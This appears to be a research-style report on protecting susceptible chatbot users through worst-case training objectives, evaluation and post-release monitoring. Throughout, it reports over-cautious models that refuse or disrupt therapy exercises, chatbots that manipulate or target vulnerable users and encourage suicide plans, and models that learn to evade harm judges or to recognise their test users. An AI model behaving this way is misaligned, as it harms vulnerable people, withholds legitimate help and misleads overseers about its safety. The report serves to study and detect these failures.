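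A pure maximum objective, which minimizes only the largest harm to any user, can block an update that helps almost everyone. Suppose an update would reduce harm by 0.02 for each of 999 users and increase it by 0.001 for one user. The total gain is almost 20,000 times the loss, but the largest harm rises from 0 to 0.001, so a developer following this objective has to refuse the update. Averaging over the two worst-affected users would reverse the decision, because their mean harm is (0.001 − 0.02)/2 = −0.0095.

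These sums use welfare, which developers rarely observe. They see instead that some users preferred the old version. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users complained of lost AI friendships and romances, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the earlier model. Probably some of them had lost something that was good for them, and others had lost something they had come to depend on. A developer who counts every complaint as a loss of welfare will overestimate how much protection harms other users.

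### The dispute over maximin

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing whatever is best for the worst-off person. Prioritarianism is a weaker view that gives extra weight to the gains and losses of people at lower levels of wellbeing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, 2025). In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a version in which the extra weight depends on being worse off than other people, not on how badly off someone is in absolute terms. The mixed objective is similar in form because its weights depend on rank. Both versions of prioritarianism allow a large enough gain to others to outweigh a loss to the worst-off, so someone who holds either can reject the change in Case A and still accept the update that leaves one user 0.001 worse off.

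However, both views rank people by wellbeing, while the objectives here rank them by harm. The two views therefore support extra weight for susceptible users only if those users are also worse off than others. That is likely for someone struggling with addiction, but Ben, in the earlier example, was still better off than Ana after losing three points. A separate reason to protect Ben is that the chatbot caused his loss, and many people think it is worse to injure someone than to withhold a small benefit from someone else.

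The best-known attack on maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi. John Rawls had argued that people would choose principles by maximin if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that this rule "would lead to absurd decisions". In one of his examples, a New Yorker has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The flight to Chicago could crash, so under maximin she should stay. Harsanyi thought people should maximise expected welfare instead. By that rule, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 users in Case A would accept the warmer chatbot, for an expected gain of 0.0096. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) favours the same rule in preference training, calling expected reward across user types the natural choice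 when a system can't observe which type it is serving.

Rawls's defence relied partly on the claim that people care much less about gains above an adequate minimum. That claim doesn't help in Case A if the welfare figures already account for this. A more relevant reply is that a gamble differs from a trade between people. The traveller to Chicago accepts a risk for her own benefit, whereas in Case A 980 people gain and 20 others lose. *Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit, 2012) discusses whether it matters morally that an act could affect several people rather than just one. Anyone who thinks it does can accept Harsanyi's advice about flights but reject his conclusion about the chatbot.

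Leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, doesn't answer Harsanyi's objection. Gibson gives a three-person example in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*. Leximin prefers welfare levels of 6, 6 and 2 to levels of 55, 5 and 2, even though one person loses 49 units and another gains only one.

A better answer is to cap serious harm and maximise the average subject to that cap. With a cap of 0.1 on each user's harm, the developer can accept the update that harms one user by 0.001 and must still reject the change in Case A. The objection still partly applies, because no gain, however large, can justify a harm of 0.101, while an update that harms 100 users by 0.099 each could pass. But absolute protection against a relapse is easier to defend than absolute protection against a trivial annoyance.

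### The charge of paternalism

Restrictions that protect a few users can look like paternalism to the rest. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes his plan to relax most of the restrictions and "treat adult users like adults". Another Fortune article (2025) reports a follow-up post in which Altman said that OpenAI wanted to help users achieve their long-term goals without being paternalistic, while responding appropriately to people in a mental health crisis. Sherwood News reported that Senator Josh Hawley, by contrast, asked how the chatbot could have been restrictive when it had been recommending that children harm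 and kill themselves.

The charge of paternalism combines two complaints. The restriction isn't really paternalistic toward the 980 users in Case A, because its purpose is to protect other people. They can object that the burden on them is unfair or too large, which is the earlier dispute again. Paternalism better describes what happens to the 20, who may want the chatbot's approval and don't get it. The reply is that they remain free to act as they like. A chatbot that stops encouraging a user to drink limits its own influence, not his choices, and manipulation would have made his decision less his own. This reply is weaker when the chatbot withholds information or refuses to discuss a subject, because that takes something away from an adult who could have used it well.

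### Over-cautious answers

If a developer heavily penalises harmful replies and the chatbot can't tell which users are susceptible, the safest policy may be to warn or refuse everyone. The experiments with worst-case objectives described earlier didn't measure over-caution, so recent evidence about it comes from ordinary safety training.

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two kinds of therapy. It used 250 scenarios for prolonged exposure, in which a patient deliberately revisits a traumatic memory. It used 146 exercises and 29 more severe variants for cognitive restructuring, in which a patient learns to question a distorted thought. Three language models scored the answers.

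The models nearly always acknowledged what the patient had said, with scores of about 0.91 to 1.00. But in the most severe exposure scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed patients who needed to stay with the memory, gave false reassurance, and inserted crisis resources into controlled exercises. On the more severe restructuring exercises, one model's task completion dropped from 92% to 71%.

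BN and colleagues blame safety training, but their main results compare milder cases with more severe ones, so they are only indirect evidence about the cause. Calming a distressed stranger may also be the right response outside a structured therapy session.

Over-caution can hurt the people a developer is trying to protect. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on 53 surveys and 16 interviews with users and mental health professionals, cites earlier findings that vulnerable people can experience a refusal as a "denial of service" and feel abandoned. *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), which relies more on argument than on measurement, challenges the common defence that caution minimises harm at scale. It argues that over-cautious health answers can seriously distress people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and that a model can reassure them when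 appropriate without becoming careless with everyone else.

A worst-case objective can prevent unhelpful caution only if the harm measure counts it. Suppose constant refusals cause 0.1 units of harm to each of the 20 susceptible users and 0.05 to each of the other 980. The total harm is 51 units, more than five times the harm to the victims in Case A. A judge that scores only manipulation would record none of it.

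### Groups that cannot improve, and groups made worse off

Group-robust training can hold back gains for other users when it puts nearly all the weight on a group whose harm no policy can reduce. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* that this can happen when one group's unavoidable loss is much larger than the others'.

*M²FGB* (2025) notes that, in convex settings, minimising the worst group's loss never hurts a better-off group unless the worse-off group improves. But the improvement can be tiny. The objective would favour a policy that cut the worst group's harm from 0.700 to 0.699 even if it raised everyone else's by 0.1. Training a whole language model also isn't a convex problem, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

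Aiming for equal outcomes also risks *levelling down*, the philosophers' term for closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. This seems to have happened in Meta's system for delivering ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing. A legal settlement required Meta to reduce differences in who saw the ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced these differences, as the settlement measured them, but also raised advertisers' costs, so the ads reached fewer people.

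Losses for the advantaged group can come with gains for the disadvantaged group. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 prediction tasks that used tables of personal data. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group received favourable decisions much more often in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group received them much less often in 31.3% to 62.5%. Earlier studies of image and language tasks had found levelling down, where the advantaged group loses and the disadvantaged group doesn't benefit.

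The worst-case objectives in this report never reward levelling down. They give every user's harm a weight of zero or more, so increasing someone's harm can't improve the score. But users with zero weight can be made worse off without changing the score. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) addresses this by searching only among models for which no group can do better without another doing worse, then choosing the one that scores best on the developer's fairness measure. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline threshold for each group, which also rules out levelling down. Neither method determines how much one group should give up for another when their interests still conflict.

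### Mixing the average and the tail

A mixed objective makes that exchange rate explicit. When the worst-affected share α of users is in the tail, each of them counts

1 + *t*/((1 − *t*)α)

times as much as anyone else. At α = 2%, a mixture with *t* = 10% counts them 6.6 times as much. An even split between average and tail sounds moderate, but it counts them 51 times as much.

Mixing also avoids an absurd result of the pure maximum, which is to reject the update that raises one user's loss by 0.001. If the developer combines the average with the maximum instead of with CVaR, they would accept that update unless the maximum makes up more than 95% of the objective.

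The mixture's protection weakens as the benefits to other users grow. At *t* = 2%, the developer rejects the change in Case A. If the 980 users gained 0.03 each instead of 0.02, the developer would accept it at the same *t*, even though every susceptible user would still lose 0.5. A cap on serious harm would prevent this, so it works well alongside the mixture, which handles ordinary trade-offs.

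If a cap is impossible to meet, the developer needs a fallback. *Projection Optimization* (2025) trains language models towards a set of targets for several rewards or groups and minimises the distance to that set. Training can still reduce this distance when no policy can meet every target, but the developer then has to accept that some users remain above the cap.

### How to choose α

With CVaR alone, α determines how much harm the gains of other users can offset. The table shows the largest loss to each of the 20 victims that the gains in Case A (0.02 for each of 980 users) could offset.

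| α | Users in the tail | Loss per victim that the gains would offset |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.98 |

At 2%, the tail contains only victims, so the objective rules out even a tiny loss to them, just as the maximum does. At 10%, the tail also contains 80 people who gain, and their gains offset a loss of up to 0.08 per victim.

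A developer can therefore decide which harm they won't accept in exchange for gains to other users, then choose α to rule it out. To rule out losses above 0.1 in this example, α can be at most 12%. This limit depends on the size of the gains and the number of victims, which both change from one update to the next. If the gains doubled, the limit would fall to 7%. It makes sense to set α well below the limit and to repeat the calculation with pessimistic estimates.

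A very small α also has drawbacks. Measuring 100 people in the tail takes 5,000 users at α = 2% and 50,000 at α = 0.2%, and noise and false reports have a larger effect as the tail shrinks. Training may also work better with a wider tail, as it did in the photograph experiment by Zhai and colleagues. But averaging over a wide tail dilutes severe harm to a much smaller group. A reasonable compromise is to train on a tail somewhat wider than the group of concern, evaluate the finished policy on a tail the size of that group, and cap the most severe harms separately.

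### Treating users differently

The cheapest protection is to be careful only with the people who need it. The detector described earlier flags 67 of the 1,000 users, including 18 of the 20 who are susceptible. Suppose the chatbot keeps its old manner with those 67 and becomes warmer with the rest:

| Policy | Gain to other users | Loss to susceptible users | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old manner with everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
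| Warmer with everyone | 19.6 | 10 | +9.6 |
| Warmer with unflagged users only | 18.62 | 1 | +17.62 |

This imperfect detector preserves 95% of the benefit and prevents 90% of the harm. The two susceptible users it misses still lose 0.5 each, so CVaR at 2% is 0.05, and a developer who looked only at CVaR would keep the old manner. A developer using a mixed objective would choose the selective policy as long as *t* was below about 26%.

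Some evidence supports tailoring protection in this way. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play AI companions, found that vulnerable groups had more volatile emotions and consistently lower emotion scores during use than healthy users, and that the differences persisted afterwards. It recommends safeguards that adapt to the user. In the fairness experiments, Chen and colleagues applied the best available method only to disadvantaged groups. Those groups still benefited, the advantaged groups kept their previous outcomes, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The system made slightly more favourable decisions in total, which is harmless for chatbot replies but may be impossible when places or loans are limited.

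OpenAI's separate rules for adults and teenagers are a simple example of treating groups of users differently. Altman said that ChatGPT would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers and give adults more autonomy. Age is easier to establish than susceptibility, but this rule gives no extra protection to an adult who depends on the chatbot. More detailed groups could cover such adults, but Brodkey and colleagues point out that training separately for every combination of overlapping groups leaves each combination with only part of the data. Identifying susceptible users to the chatbot also makes them easier to manipulate.

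### Regret instead of raw harm

Regret removes the harm that no policy could have prevented. If *h*ᵢ(π) is the harm to user *i* under policy π, then

regretᵢ(π) = *h*ᵢ(π) − min over π′ of *h*ᵢ(π′),

and the developer minimises the largest regret of any user.

Suppose one user loses 0.7 compared with not using the chatbot, because any version takes up time he would have spent with friends. What happens to a second user depends on the policy:

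| Policy | Harm to first user | Harm to second user | Largest harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Over-cautious | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Honest | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The largest harm is the same under these policies, as it was for the user who lost sleep over any version of the chatbot, but the largest regret differs. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses regret for the same reason when training agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Training that concentrates on the lowest scores may select only hopeless situations, from which the agent learns nothing. Using regret instead excludes those situations.

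Regret also includes missed gains, which makes it less conservative than the maximum. If the developer can only accept or refuse the update that makes one user worse off by 0.001, the largest regret is 0.001 from accepting and 0.02 from refusing, so the developer accepts. In Case A, the largest regret is 0.5 from accepting and 0.02 from refusing, so the developer refuses. Both decisions seem right, but the largest regret still doesn't depend on how many people are affected. If manipulation made one user better off by 0.6 and 20 others worse off by 0.5 each, minimising the largest regret would mean choosing the manipulation. Anyone who thinks that causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit should also keep a cap on harm.

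Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show how unavoidable error can mislead ordinary DRO. A model has to give one estimate for two populations. In the first, every value is 0.1. In the second, values are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5. The available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is the squared error:

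| Estimate | Loss, first population | Loss, second population | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) selects 0.6, which gains 0.03 in the second population but gives up 0.21 in the first. It does so even though 0.25 of the loss in the second population is pure chance. The regret objective selects 0.3.

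They also give an example in which minimizing the largest regret does worse than DRO. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two populations, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second looks clearly better, and DRO selects it. A third model has losses of 0 and 1. It is useless to the second population, but its loss of 0 sets the standard against which regret is measured in the first. The largest regret is therefore 0.5 for the first model and slightly more for the second, so minimizing it selects the first model.

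The developer also has to know the best attainable result. Mo and colleagues estimate it by first training a separate model for each group, which is expensive for chatbots and unreliable for a group with few members. For individual users, a practical substitute is to use an honest policy as the baseline. Harm measured against that policy would equal regret if it were the best possible policy for everybody, so a developer who already uses this baseline gets most of the benefit. The best attainable result can also change when a better model becomes available, and a chatbot with low regret today could then have high regret. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), a study of heart transplant allocation, notes that a regret bound for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another.

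### Regret when the reward model is uncertain

The most developed use of regret in language-model training concerns errors in the reward model. It doesn't compare groups of users. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the problem that a policy can keep improving its score on a learned reward model after its real quality has begun to fall. They consider every distribution of rewards *P* within a distance δ of the learned one, and choose the policy π that solves

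min over π of max over *P* of [max over β of *J*_P(β) − *J*_P(π)].

*J*_P(π) is the policy's expected reward if *P* is correct, and β is the best policy in that case. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the rewards have to move to turn one distribution into another. For a single prompt, the responses' average rewards can change by δ in total. The worst change adds all of δ to the average reward of one response, typically one that scores well but that the policy seldom gives.

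Suppose two responses have learned rewards of 1 and 0.5, and δ is 1. Ordinary DRO, which protects the policy's worst-case reward, gives each response a probability of 50%, even though the first scored better. The regret objective gives them 75% and 25%. As δ grows, its probabilities approach an even split but still favour the better-scoring response.

There are far too many possible responses to list, so the training method uses samples. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses and the reward model scores them. The method then adds a bonus that estimates how much each response matters to the worst case, and runs an otherwise standard GRPO update. It also increases δ as the policy moves away from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable there.

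Wang and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. A separate reward model, not used for training updates, scored the results. The table gives each method's peak improvement over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret objective with a growing δ | 1.43 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 |
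| Regret objective, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ordinary DRO | 0.79 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) did worse than training without a robustness objective, which shows excessive caution. The regret objective avoided this drop in performance, but only its full version beat ordinary GRPO. Another model, rather than people, judged the results, and a developer without such a judge wouldn't know when performance had peaked.

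This method is meant to recover a reward that averages over users, so it would not protect a susceptible minority even if it worked perfectly. To protect that minority with the same formula, a developer would have to replace the plausible reward models with the harms to different users or groups, and estimate the best attainable result for each.

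## Checking whether susceptible users are protected

A developer who has trained a chatbot on a worst-case objective still needs evidence that the chatbot protects susceptible users. Low harm scores during training are weak evidence, because the chatbot may have learned to cause harm that the judge doesn't detect, or memorised how to treat its training users. Public benchmarks aren't enough either, since they missed the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments. The developer therefore has to test the chatbot on users like the ones it might harm.

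### Testing by level of vulnerability

The simplest test simulates users at several levels of vulnerability and reports the results for each level separately, as SIM-VAIL does for diagnoses and intents. The judge needs information about the user, as Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues showed in *Safe for Whom?* (2025) for advice on health and personal finance. They wrote general questions based on Reddit posts and had professionals in the two fields describe clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without the profiles. A judge model scored the same answers for safety from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it.

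Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With one, they scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability clients. For clients in the middle, the profile barely changed finance scores but lowered health scores to about 4. All three models showed this pattern. As in Case A, the chatbot treated everyone alike and harmed a few, so a judge who pictured an average user missed the harm.

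Users might prevent this by saying more about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five personal facts to each question. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score that the judge gave without a profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, though the two lists largely overlapped.

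The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody checked the judge's scores against experts' ratings. The judge might also mark down any answer, however good, to a client described as indebted, ill and isolated. Scoring an honest baseline's answers to the same clients would show how much of the gap is due to the chatbot.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe test. It simulated six people in a suicidal crisis, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, each at two stages: suicidal thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning. At each stage, each person had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, for a total of 960 conversations. The chatbots were the public versions of six products, with Character.AI tested in three roles. A judge model flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging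 a plan or discouraging professional help.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist role | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully role | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend role | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two safest chatbots had at least one flag in nearly half their conversations. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them, so it would have passed a test of whether a chatbot notices distress. The results also varied a good deal between people. At the planning stage, the companion apps averaged 8.9 flags per conversation with a 26-year-old woman and 29.2 with the widow.

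Each combination of person, stage and chatbot was tested in only ten conversations, so the finer comparisons are unreliable. A chatbot with no serious failure in ten conversations could still fail about a quarter of the time. Even the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, over 120 conversations each, could be due to chance. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but agreeing on a definition doesn't show that the judge applied it correctly. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge model could favour some companies' products. Since every simulated person was in crisis, the results can't show whether the chatbots treat people in crisis worse than other people.

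### Matched pairs

A developer can test whether a chatbot treats susceptible users worse by creating pairs of simulated users who are identical except for their susceptibility. Williams and colleagues did this by writing two versions of the restaurant owner. The vulnerability profiles in *Safe for Whom?* differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of any one trait. Jiang and colleagues came closer by changing a single sentence in a customer's message.

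Each pair needs two comparisons. A judge who doesn't know which user is which can compare the replies, and a judge who has both profiles can compare the harm. Together they distinguish three kinds of chatbot:

| Chatbot | Difference in replies | Difference in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer with everyone, as in Case A | None | Large |
| Manipulates susceptible users, as in Case B | Large | Large |
| Takes more care with susceptible users | Some | Small |

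Comparing only the replies would clear the first chatbot and cast suspicion on the third.

Pairing also reduces the number of users needed, because whatever the two users share affects both scores and largely cancels out in the difference between them. If scores within pairs correlate at 0.8, matched pairs need a fifth as many users as two unrelated groups for the same precision.

The developer should vary the cue that suggests a user is susceptible, and in some pairs reveal it only in the second or third message. Williams and colleagues' models could target people by a favourite colour, so a chatbot might behave well when a profile contains the word "gullible" and badly when a user's tone suggests the same thing.

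### The tail beside the average

Every test report should give the average harm overall, CVaR at one or more levels, and the average harm in each group of concern. It should also state how many users each figure is based on and how much of the tail could be due to measurement error.

A large improvement in the average may not help the worst-affected users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% in several areas of mental health. Suppose 100 users had each been getting ten such responses a month. After a 65% reduction, each might get three or four, or 65 might get none while the other 35 still get ten, and only per-user figures would show which had happened.

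Small groups require large samples. A developer who picks users at random needs about 2,000 of them for a 95% chance of including at least 30 members of a group that makes up 2% of users, and about 40,000 if the group is one in 1,000. Thirty members may still be too few. If each user's harm score has an error of 0.3, the mean for 30 people is uncertain by about 0.11 either way, so the developer could detect the harm of 0.5 in Case B but not a harm of 0.05. With simulated users, the developer can create as many members of the group as needed, but then has to weight them by their real share when estimating the tail for the whole population.

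A test can find no severe harm even when the true rate is high enough to affect many users. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance is about 5% for 300 trials, so 300 trials without a case rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 people in a service with a million users. To rule out rates above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a case.

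### Fresh users

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated conversations with the same simulated user are not. If 30 simulated users have ten conversations each, and outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 conversations provide about as much information as

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent ones. A clean result then allows a rate of about 5%. Adding new users would help far more than adding conversations with the same 30.

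These users should be new to the chatbot as well. A developer can keep separate sets of users for training, for choosing between versions of the policy, and for the final test. The chosen version tends to look safer than it is, and the final test set corrects for this. That set works only once, because once the developer changes the chatbot in response to the results, those users become part of the training process.

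Simulated test users need to differ from the training users in more than name and age. If the same model plays both groups, they may share a writing style that the chatbot has learned to respond to carefully. A better test uses a different model to play the users, different authors for their profiles, and opening messages from real conversations. If harm is much higher with these users than with the training users, the chatbot has probably learned to recognise its training users rather than to be careful with susceptible users in general.

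### A statistical guarantee for the tail

A developer may want a guarantee instead of an estimate. Conformal methods provide one by using a set of rated examples to choose a setting that keeps risk within a limit on new examples from the same source. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply the idea to CVaR. Their method leaves the model as it is and filters its replies:

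1. Collect a random sample of prompts and generate several replies to each.
2. Have people rate how harmful each reply is, and score the same replies with an automatic scorer.
3. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, keep the replies below it and record the worst human rating among them for each prompt.
4. Calculate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
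5. Choose the highest cut-off at which the result stays within the cap, provided it also does so at every lower cut-off.

In use, the chatbot generates replies until one scores below the cut-off. The developer can be, say, 95% confident that the CVaR of human-rated harm is within the cap for new prompts of the same kind. This holds even if the automatic scorer is poor, because a poor scorer only makes the cut-off stricter, so the chatbot discards more replies. The main version of the guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows very large. Two cautious versions hold for small samples too, but discard more replies.

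Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, using 60% of the prompts to choose the cut-off and the rest to check it. CVaR stayed within the cap under all three versions. However, they used a toxicity classifier in place of the human raters, and the narrowest tail they tested was the worst 10%.

The guarantee covers only what the ratings measure, over the population that supplied the data. The tail is over prompts and replies, so it could include occasional bad replies to any user and give little weight to a few users whom the chatbot harms repeatedly. A developer could rate each user's total harm instead, but the method requires harm to rise with the cut-off. In a long conversation, changing an early reply changes everything that follows, so total harm might not rise that way. The method also counts a refusal as harmless, so a chatbot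 that refused everyone would meet any cap on harm, even if its refusals harmed people who felt abandoned.

The guarantee can also fail after release because the mix of users changes, as Chen, Shen and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier calculation about who keeps using a chatbot, manipulation raised the share of susceptible users from 2% to 7.5%. If each susceptible user loses 0.5 and nobody else is harmed, CVaR at 10% rises from 0.1 to 0.375, although the chatbot treats each person as before. Reweighting the old data to match the new population might correct for this, but the developer would have to know how the population had changed.

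Changing the model has a similar effect. The cut-off depends on how human ratings relate to automatic scores for one particular model's replies. If the developer then trains the model to do well on the automatic scorer, it may learn subtle manipulation that scores below the old cut-off. Each new version therefore needs a new cut-off, based on new replies and new human ratings.

### Monitoring after release

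Real conversations can reveal harms that no simulated user was written to expose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first screened out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the potential to distort a user's beliefs, to replace the user's moral judgement, or to take over decisions that depend on the user's values. It also rated how vulnerable the user seemed. The researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected users' privacy.

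Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each had rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose steadily with the user's vulnerability. The same model rated vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same transcript, which may have strengthened the association, but we would still expect to see one if susceptible users were at greater risk.

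Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Thumbs-up data may therefore help detect harms that users notice, but training on it could reward harms they miss. These ratings are evidence from real people that measured reward and harm can rise together, although nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply.

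The rates are rough estimates. The classifier's rating was within one level of the human one in over 95% of test cases, but there were only four levels, so calling a severe case moderate counted as close agreement. The study also mainly measured the potential for harm, because a single transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

Rates per conversation also don't show how many people are affected. Suppose every user has 100 conversations, and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. Then 0.076% of users could have only severe conversations, or the risk could be the same for everyone, with about 7% of users having at least one. Susceptible users may also talk to the chatbot much more than others. To estimate a tail over users, a developer has to link each person's conversations, which requires stronger privacy protection than analysing them separately.

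OpenAI published both kinds of rate for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages. The two figures for suicide aren't strictly comparable, because the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, the percentages amount to about 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people appear in more than one row.

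These figures count people who show signs of distress or attachment, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse, but they show how small the groups of concern can be. A random sample would need about 57,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least 30 from the first row. If a chatbot caused each person in that row a harm of 0.5 and harmed nobody else, CVaR at 2% would be only 0.0175. A developer who wants to protect these users needs to report the harm to them separately.

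OpenAI warns that when cases are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures considerably. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 users correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. If the true number of cases halved, the share of users flagged would fall only from 1.06% to 1.03%. The developer should have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged users and use the results to correct the estimate.

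Trends are also hard to interpret because users may change along with the models. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people had begun giving feedback, or users had become more willing to discuss their problems. A developer can separate the effect of a new policy from the other explanations by randomly assigning a small share of users to an honest baseline policy and keeping them on it. The new policy is the likely cause if harm rises only among its users, but if harm rises in both groups, the users or the measurements have probably changed. Following up both groups after several weeks, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, would also reveal harms that don't appear in the conversations.

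### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Average harm falls but CVaR doesn't | The improvement has gone to users who were already faring well |
| Safety scores drop when the judge sees the user's profile | The replies suit an average user and may harm vulnerable ones |
| In matched pairs, the susceptible user gets different replies and suffers more harm | The chatbot is targeting susceptible users |
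| Harm is low for the training users and high for fresh ones | The chatbot has learned to recognise its training users |
| Thumbs-up rise most among susceptible users | The chatbot may be manipulating them, so their outcomes need checking |
| Measured harm falls but outcomes at follow-up don't improve | The chatbot has learned to hide harm from the judge |
| Measured harm falls while refusals rise | The chatbot has become over-cautious |
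| The rate per user rises while the rate per conversation stays the same | The harm is spreading to more people |
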